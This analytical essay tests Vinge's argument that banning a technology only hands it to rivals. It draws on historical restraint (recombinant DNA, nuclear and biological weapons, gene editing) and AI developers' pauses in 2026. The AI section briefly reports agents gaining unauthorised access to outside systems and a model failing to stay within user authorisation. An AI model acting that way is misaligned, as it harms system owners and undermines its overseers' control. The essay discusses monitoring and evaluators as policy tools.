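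Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no particular inventor is necessary, so if one laboratory stops, another will probably make the same discovery soon. But the inventors in the historical cases were not trying to stop, so those cases are poor evidence about what happens if all the laboratories able to make the discovery stop together.

Another problem with the argument from the convergence of separate civilisations is that convergence can take a very long time. People in Mesoamerica invented writing independently, but more than two thousand years after people in Mesopotamia. This suggests that similar societies may eventually reach similar technologies, but with delays longer than most states have lasted. Nobody chose that delay, so it does not show that people can delay a technology deliberately.

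### When belief in a race creates one

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, much of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. People who believe that AGI is certain to arrive have a strong reason to want to be first, and their efforts bring it closer. On this account, Vinge's claim that the singularity is inevitable helps make it inevitable.

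The two-state example shows when this can happen. Suppose r is 0.20, so that each state will hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Then an influential writer persuades both governments that no rival ever holds back. The payoffs haven't changed, but each state now puts the chance that the other will hold back at zero, so both race. Each has an expected payoff of −8 instead of the 4 it could have had. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that the writer was right.

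If r is 0.05, the same writer makes no difference, because both states would have raced anyway. The belief is therefore self-fulfilling only in an assurance game, and anyone who blames the race on rhetoric has to show that the states are in one. Fisher and Severini do not model this. They argue from the competitive pressure that the belief creates, and think recognising how uncertain AGI is would give governments and others more room to act.

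A state that holds back because it mistakenly trusts a racing rival can also expect a bad result, −14, the worst available. Telling governments to be optimistic is therefore bad advice unless they have some evidence about what the rival is doing. The chance of detection matters in both games because it deters cheats in a prisoner's dilemma and lets honest states recognise each other in an assurance game.

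### Inevitable, but when?

People who call superhuman intelligence inevitable may mean either that somebody will build it eventually or that nobody can delay or shape it. The first claim is much easier to defend but has far fewer practical consequences.

Suppose there is a fixed chance each year, above zero, that someone will build superhuman intelligence. The probability that it has been built then approaches 1 over time. The expected wait is two years if the chance is 50 per cent a year, and a century if it is 1 per cent. Both cases count as inevitable in the first sense. But a government that lowered the chance from 50 to 1 per cent would give people, on average, ninety-eight more years to work out how to build it safely, and would change who built it and under what rules.

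Superhuman intelligence also need not arrive eventually if the chance of building it keeps shrinking. If that chance is 10 per cent in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the probability that anyone ever builds it is only about 19 per cent. The chance could shrink like this if a ban became an ordinary part of international life and institutions grew more experienced at enforcing it.

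A determinist would expect the chance to rise instead, with good reason. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a project that only two superpowers could afford becomes affordable for dozens of companies, and then for small groups. An agreement between the two superpowers then covers a shrinking share of those who could carry out the project, and inspectors have to find ever smaller projects. A pause that doesn't restrict chip-making or published research would therefore get harder to maintain every year, even if all its original members still wanted it.

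## Technologies that were slowed or given up

Vinge's claim that forbidding a useful advance merely hands it to someone else would be undermined by any useful technology that everyone able to build it left alone for long. Several researchers have looked for such cases. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten fields in which she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed valuable work, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including radiological "death dust" and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

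Many of these examples show only that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. A case counts against Vinge only if the technology would benefit whoever builds it, at least two parties could build it, and all of them choose not to.

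The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would fall mainly on others. Its most striking case is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more by the middle of the century. On these figures, several governments could profit from doing it alone, but none has done it. Most of the benefit is decades away, however, so the temptation may not be at its strongest yet.

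The group's other two cases are weaker. By its estimates, nuclear power is cheaper and safer than coal, but Italy banned it and American regulators made plants about ten times as expensive to build. France kept building them, as Vinge would have predicted. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna would not have earned much of the value of the lives saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is that it is often unclear who could have captured the benefit.

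### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz had not seriously considered the danger before, and she gave up the experiment.

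Three years later the technique, called recombinant DNA, had become much easier. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk, and that the delay might mean some worthwhile experiments never happened.

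The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that researchers universally observed the moratorium, although any laboratory with the right enzymes could have broken it and there were no inspectors. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work should resume behind physical and biological barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) kept a few experiments on hold, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them because it funded most of the research.

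The pause only delayed the research, and it was too short to show much about the effect of competition. The years after it are a better test, because by then there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which joined a race to clone the gene for insulin.

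Competition did strain the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. Yi also cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

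But Genentech won the race without breaking the rules. It built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict because the gene carried no unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA. This method happened to remove the hazard, so the restriction achieved its purpose by changing which method succeeded, although a determinist could call the episode proof that ambitious people find a way round any ban. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. The restraint ended mainly because people learned more about the danger, so its end is a poor precedent for a technology whose danger turns out to be real.

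### Cloned and edited people

Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018. Yet thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no army has cloned its most effective soldiers. No binding worldwide treaty forbids human cloning, but many countries have their own bans.

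Armies would probably have gained little from cloning. A cloned soldier takes eighteen years to grow up, might not share the original's temperament, and costs far more than a recruit. Infertile couples have other treatments. Cloning therefore shows that countries can follow the same rule for decades without a treaty, but not that they would do so if a rival could profit by breaking it.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit, offers greater benefits. It might spare families from diseases such as Huntington's, and Grace argues that it would make a country more competitive. When the editing tool CRISPR made it practical, scientists responded as they had in the 1970s. *Trust in Science* describes how informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on some uses and then to a larger conference.

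In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that a court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and confirmed that a third edited baby existed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* reports that his team had falsified regulatory paperwork.

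He's experiment shows that one determined laboratory could defeat the restraint. It also shows that detection was weak, since people learned of the births when he wanted them to, and a more discreet scientist might have escaped notice. The aftermath fits Vinge's argument less well, because China punished He rather than treating him as the pioneer of a new industry, and nobody rushed to catch up with China.

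The restraint on gene editing may be weakening. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes several American startups interested in editing embryos for pregnancy. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. For *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026), NPR visited Origin's laboratory, where scientists test editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Making babies this way is still illegal in the United States, and the companies are trying to show that the method is safe and get the law changed. If they succeed, the restraint will have been a delay, like the pause on recombinant DNA.

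### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and note that the convention has no provisions for verification, partly because weapons programmes are hard to identify. For example, a fermenter used to grow anthrax looks much like one used to make vaccines.

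The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest the world had seen. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after seventeen years of violations. The accident and Pasechnik's defection did more to expose the programme than anything in the treaty.

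Biological weapons are the clearest example of what Vinge predicted, up to a point. The United States gave them up and its main rival, the Soviet Union, got ahead, but the lead brought no visible advantage. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. When Western governments learned about the Soviet programme, they did not restart their own.

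Imperiale and Casadevall credit the Biological Weapons Convention with keeping people safe, and note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years. But states had rarely used such weapons before 1975 either, so it is uncertain how much the treaty helped. States probably held back mostly because those with other weapons had little to gain from biological ones.

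### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were clearly valuable in 1946. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work. It would inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, rejected the plan and wanted the Americans to disarm first. It tested its own weapon in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

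Leaders in both countries understood the danger and went ahead, as Vinge said governments would with superhuman intelligence. The plan's failure also fits the assurance game, because each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed. It is unclear from the historical facts whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb.

Later agreements required less. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Governments could detect such tests from fallout and other signals without sending inspectors. At the time they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the agreement did not cover underground tests. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither caught up with the superpowers as a result.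 No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since.

AI Impacts suggests that test bans probably helped stop nuclear bombs from getting more powerful, since the most powerful one ever exploded was tested in 1961. The superpowers also had less use for enormous bombs as their missiles became more accurate, and meanwhile they built tens of thousands of smaller warheads. The 1963 test ban treaty is good evidence that rivals can give up an activity if they can watch each other doing it and have a substitute.

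The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a more impressive example. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them in 2026. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of these states had only considered building a bomb and so gave up very little, but South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

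The states that held back from building nuclear weapons could have gained a powerful deterrent, and dozens had the industry to build one. Many of them had nuclear-armed allies who promised to defend them, and most would have faced sanctions or isolation if they had gone ahead. Inspectors check declared nuclear sites, but they missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century, even though some members cheated and some states never joined.

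Some countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, but others have, and the invention has not been reversed. This fits Vinge's claim, which requires only that at least one country that can build a dangerous weapon will do so.

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin told how the Japanese then went back from guns to the sword for more than two centuries, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained warrior. People who think societies can reject technology often repeat the story, and Maas's list includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban".

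The Tokugawa government, which ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, licensed gunmakers and restricted who could own guns, but it never banned guns altogether. Regional lords kept firearms in their armouries, and farmers used them to drive wild boar and deer from their fields. Japanese guns improved very little in this period, most likely because Japan was at peace and armies had no reason to pay for better ones. The government also wanted to keep weapons away from possible rebels, and had little to fear from abroad as long as foreign powers left Japan alone.

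After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords and the government bought and copied modern weapons as fast as they could. Japan's earlier neglect of such weapons was therefore closer to a long lapse in demand than to renunciation. The lapse lasted only while competition was weak, which fits Dafoe's argument that selection between societies eventually favours useful technologies, although in this case it took more than two hundred years.

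### The cases side by side

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Who could have defected | How breaches came to light | How long restraint held | Renunciation or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Earlier research and drugs | Any well-equipped laboratory | Rumours, then a university inquiry | 7 months, then strict rules | Delay |
| Human cloning | Probably small | Skilled fertility laboratories | No confirmed breach | About 30 years | Renunciation so far |
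| Heritable gene editing | Fewer inherited diseases | Clinics and startups | The scientist announced it | Until 2018, and again since | Undecided |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Any state with a drug industry | A leak and a defector | Since 1975, except by cheats | Renunciation by most states |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Easier development of large bombs | Every nuclear power | Fallout and other signals | Since 1963 for three powers, since 1980 for all | Renunciation, with a substitute |
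| Possession of nuclear weapons | A strong deterrent | Dozens of industrial states | Inspection, spying and tests | Since 1970 for most states | Renunciation by most states, none by the first builders |
| Better firearms in Japan | Military strength | Regional lords | Government controls at home | About two centuries, in part | Delay |

Restraint lasted longest where the technology offered little advantage or those holding back had something else to rely on. Good detection helped but was not essential, since human cloning has no inspectors and biological weapons have hardly any. A breach usually did not end the restraint. Most other scientists and states continued to hold back after He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, the Soviet biological weapons programme and North Korea's bomb, although a strict reading of Vinge's argument implies that each breach should have set off a race.

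### How far to trust the record

All these cases were collected by people looking for examples of restraint. Maas has compiled a longlist of about 160 candidates, and says that many need much more investigation. Even if all 160 were sound, they would show that restraint is possible, not that it is common. Estimating how often it works would require counting the failures too. If there were 200 serious attempts to stop a useful technology, 160 successes would be a success rate of 80 per cent, but if there were 5,000, the rate would be about 3 per cent.

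Maas thinks the list is more likely to be too short, because weapons that states planned but never built are little remembered, and some left no record at all. He adds that historians tend to assume an abandoned technology never worked. That does happen, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an abandoned technology had an advantage. He says, for example, that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But batteries of the time were also heavy and ran down quickly, which made electric cars poorly suited to touring. If that decided the outcome, nobody gave up an advantage by choosing petrol.

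The size of the forgone advantage is especially hard to establish, because nobody can observe the benefits of a technology that was never built. AI Impacts' estimates of the costs and benefits of geoengineering each span a factor of ten. Motives are no easier to establish, since a government that cancels a project because it is too expensive may prefer to say it did so on principle.

### Two readings

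A defender of Vinge can argue that the technologies in the table that were successfully restrained were ones that hardly anyone wanted. On this view, cloned soldiers were useless, biological weapons were redundant for countries with nuclear ones, and Japan had no enemies at the time. Where the advantage was large, as with the atomic bomb, at least two countries developed the technology within a few years. The defender can conclude that competition defeats prohibition whenever a technology is worth competing for.

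This explanation is plausible for most of the cases individually, but it risks becoming circular when applied to all of them. If the only evidence that a technology lacked value is that people gave it up, no case could count against the claim. A defender needs a measure of value that does not depend on whether people gave the technology up. Such a measure exists for nuclear weapons, because many governments spent money on them before stopping, and Kennedy's forecast shows that a well-informed observer expected far more of those governments to continue.

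On the other reading, people partly decide how much a technology is worth to whoever builds it. A company that infected volunteers against the rules might lose its licence and reputation, and a country that builds a bomb may lose trade. Alliances, laws and disgust change what a builder stands to gain or lose, so a useful technology can still be a bad choice for each party that could build it. This contradicts I1, the premise that every advance gives a large advantage to whoever has it. The nuclear record after 1970 supports this reading well, but it also shows that such pressure takes decades of diplomacy and does not sway every state.

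Both readings are compatible with very long delays. AI Impacts finds that most global pauses in its evidence have lasted about fifty years, with much less evidence for pauses of close to a thousand years. A fifty-year delay in building superhuman intelligence would give two more generations time to prepare.

AI is harder to slow or give up than any technology in the table. Maas observes that states and companies found it easier to abandon technologies that needed long development with no profitable products along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has many competing developers, and companies already sell systems that fall well short of superhuman intelligence, so development is profitable at every stage, as Vinge expected. A finished AI model is also software, so a thief could copy it in hours, while someone who stole the design of an atomic bomb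 would still need the uranium.

Some features make AI easier to restrain. AI Impacts notes that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and that the largest models need a lot of expensive, traceable hardware. It also argues that stopping an invention is easier than stopping its spread, because the first version requires a rare concentration of talent and money, while imitators already know that it can be done and roughly how.

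Inspectors would still have trouble telling a data centre that trains a dangerous model from one that updates a search engine. They could also afford fewer failures. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that most countries obey prevents most of the waste. A single superhuman machine might endanger everyone. If so, a treaty that worked only as well as the one on nuclear weapons, which nine countries have, would fail.

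## What AI companies and governments did under competition, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. By May Google was training Gemini, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

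Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if people were in deadly fear of it. Many developers were not very afraid in 2023, so that year's events are a limited test of his claim, though they look like what he predicted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have had to stop, so he is not neutral. But if other developers agreed with him, the letter failed partly because they saw little use in stopping, whatever their rivals did. The events of 2026 test Vinge's claim better, because by then the leading developers said they were worried.

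### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

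These changes are the best evidence in the companies' own documents for Vinge's argument. Both companies anticipated that caution could give others the advantage, and decided in advance that they might be less cautious if it did. If every developer followed Anthropic's revised rule, only a leader well ahead of the others would ever have to pause, so nobody would have to in a close race.

The rule does allow a pause, though, and Anthropic has held models back since adopting it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The written policy was therefore a poor guide to what the company did, which is a reason to be careful with promises of either kind.

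### Money and the White House

The AI industry spends more on computing than companies probably would if they expected to stop. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

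A company can use a data centre to serve existing models or do safety research, so these sums do not prove that development must continue. But OpenAI has to pay for the computing it has ordered, and it was losing far more money than Anthropic while earning less. Those payments become harder to make the longer it goes without a better model to sell. Past spending therefore adds to the pressure that Vinge described, even though the companies chose to spend the money.

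President Trump also refused to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global decisions about the technology. Each side treated a proposal to slow down as a way to lose to the other. But Trump gave no sign of being frightened, so his answer does not show that a frightened government would refuse to slow down.

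### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during training and testing. Both companies then held back some of their work.

How much this counts against Vinge depends on what the companies held back. A company that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales, but its staff can still use the model to build the next one. To delay superhuman intelligence, the company has to train less or use AI less in its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

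OpenAI went further than that in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Before that, OpenAI had suspended its staff's access to one model that misbehaved, then restored access under closer monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune also reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued.

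The new safeguards continued to use computing power after the pause ended. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. If the company could not add chips, it could do about 17 per cent less of that work. This slows development a little for as long as the monitoring lasts, whereas a company can partly make up for a two-week pause afterwards.

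A second pause came in September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems and repaired those they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training.

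On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI never released it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

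Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer and halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders. Its longest delay in training was still under way in early December. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, with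 over a hundred more employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

| Step | What the company gave up | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic paused some of its own training in the same summer |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September |
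| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned October release | Permanently, but GPT-6.2 came in November | Google and Anthropic released new models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, not yet over | OpenAI and Google released new models |

Each of these steps bound only the company that took it, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing its criteria by rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

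Vinge's defenders can say that these pauses also served the companies' commercial interests. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control. This is a fair point about motives, but it also weakens premise I1, that every advance brings a large advantage to whoever has it. If a more capable model is also harder to control, its maker may gain nothing by releasing it before fixing the problem. It is harder to say what a company would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

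Outsiders also have difficulty checking what a company has given up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The one piece of independent support is the stock-market filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors, before selling shares to the public, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something. Anthropic still released products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

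### Whether rivals took the advantage

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said that the last of them ranked first on one index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and the ranking was Google's own claim, so this is thin evidence that Google overtook anyone, but it does show that Google kept releasing models despite two other companies' worries.

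Release dates are a poor measure of what a rival gained from a pause, because companies finish training a model well before they release it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, but must have trained it earlier. Showing that the pause set OpenAI back relative to its rivals would require comparing each company's later models with those it would have built without the pause, which nobody can observe.

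In a statement on 30 November, reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Its sales stalled afterwards. The Hindustan Times article, a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. But the report attributes much of this to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, and there is no good way to separate the effect of an 11-day pause from that.

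Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks out of caution and did not obviously suffer for it in the short term. It raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

### Attempts to slow down together

Developers also began to ask for agreements that would cover their rivals. After the July incident, several leading safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, a more modest request than the one made in 2023. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools for this "across labs and across countries". The letter was not binding, but people running the leading companies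 adopted its language.

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He promised to take the first step immediately, whatever anyone else did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call to pace development and also promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment.

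Evaluators address detection (C3), because a rival is more likely to believe that a company has paused if an outsider has seen it. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities that the company then had to deal with. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither company has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Companies could more easily keep a promise of access if inspectors needed to see less. For example, to confirm that a company has not started a large training run, inspectors might only need to see how it uses its chips.

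Antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply together, may also prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's suggestion that governments grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Part of what makes competition hard to restrain is therefore a law that governments chose and could change. Karpf (2026) argues more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. He also doubts that Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Rules that preserve companies' relative positions can benefit the leader, which makes its support for them less surprising and gives its competitors a reason to object.

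The American government did more than its president's statements suggested. On 29 September, Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord covers more developers than any of the pauses did, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also does not require anyone to train fewer or weaker models. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a series of talks on superintelligence. These measures make it easier for rivals to learn what the others are doing, but neither government gave up any AI development.

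By the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had called for a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, exempting safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of models before the dangerous level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

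His arithmetic is right, but a waiting period could matter more in a runaway than it does now, because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. If each generation doubled some measure of ability, that measure would grow about 67 million-fold in a year with the shorter wait and 16-fold with the longer one. These figures exaggerate the benefit, since older models could go on doing research during the wait. Amodei's rule would also have to bind every leading developer, or the company with the shortest wait would move ahead.

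OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, asking developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise them as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits, whereas Amodei would give public agencies the power to block training. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's suggested measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare between laboratories. As of early December 2026, nobody had solved these problems of detection and enforcement (C3 and C4).

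### How much delay one company can cause

Even a long pause by one company has a limited effect on when the world gets a new capability. Suppose the leader is L months ahead of the next developer and stops for P months, while the other carries on as before. The capability then arrives late by whichever is smaller, P or L, because after L months the other developer has it. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. With leads in that range, the delays are:

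| Who stops | Lead over the best developer who continues | Delay from a 6-week pause | Delay from a 1-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| All American companies | 9 months | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| All developers able to compete | Nobody continues | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| A company that is not in the lead | None | None | None |

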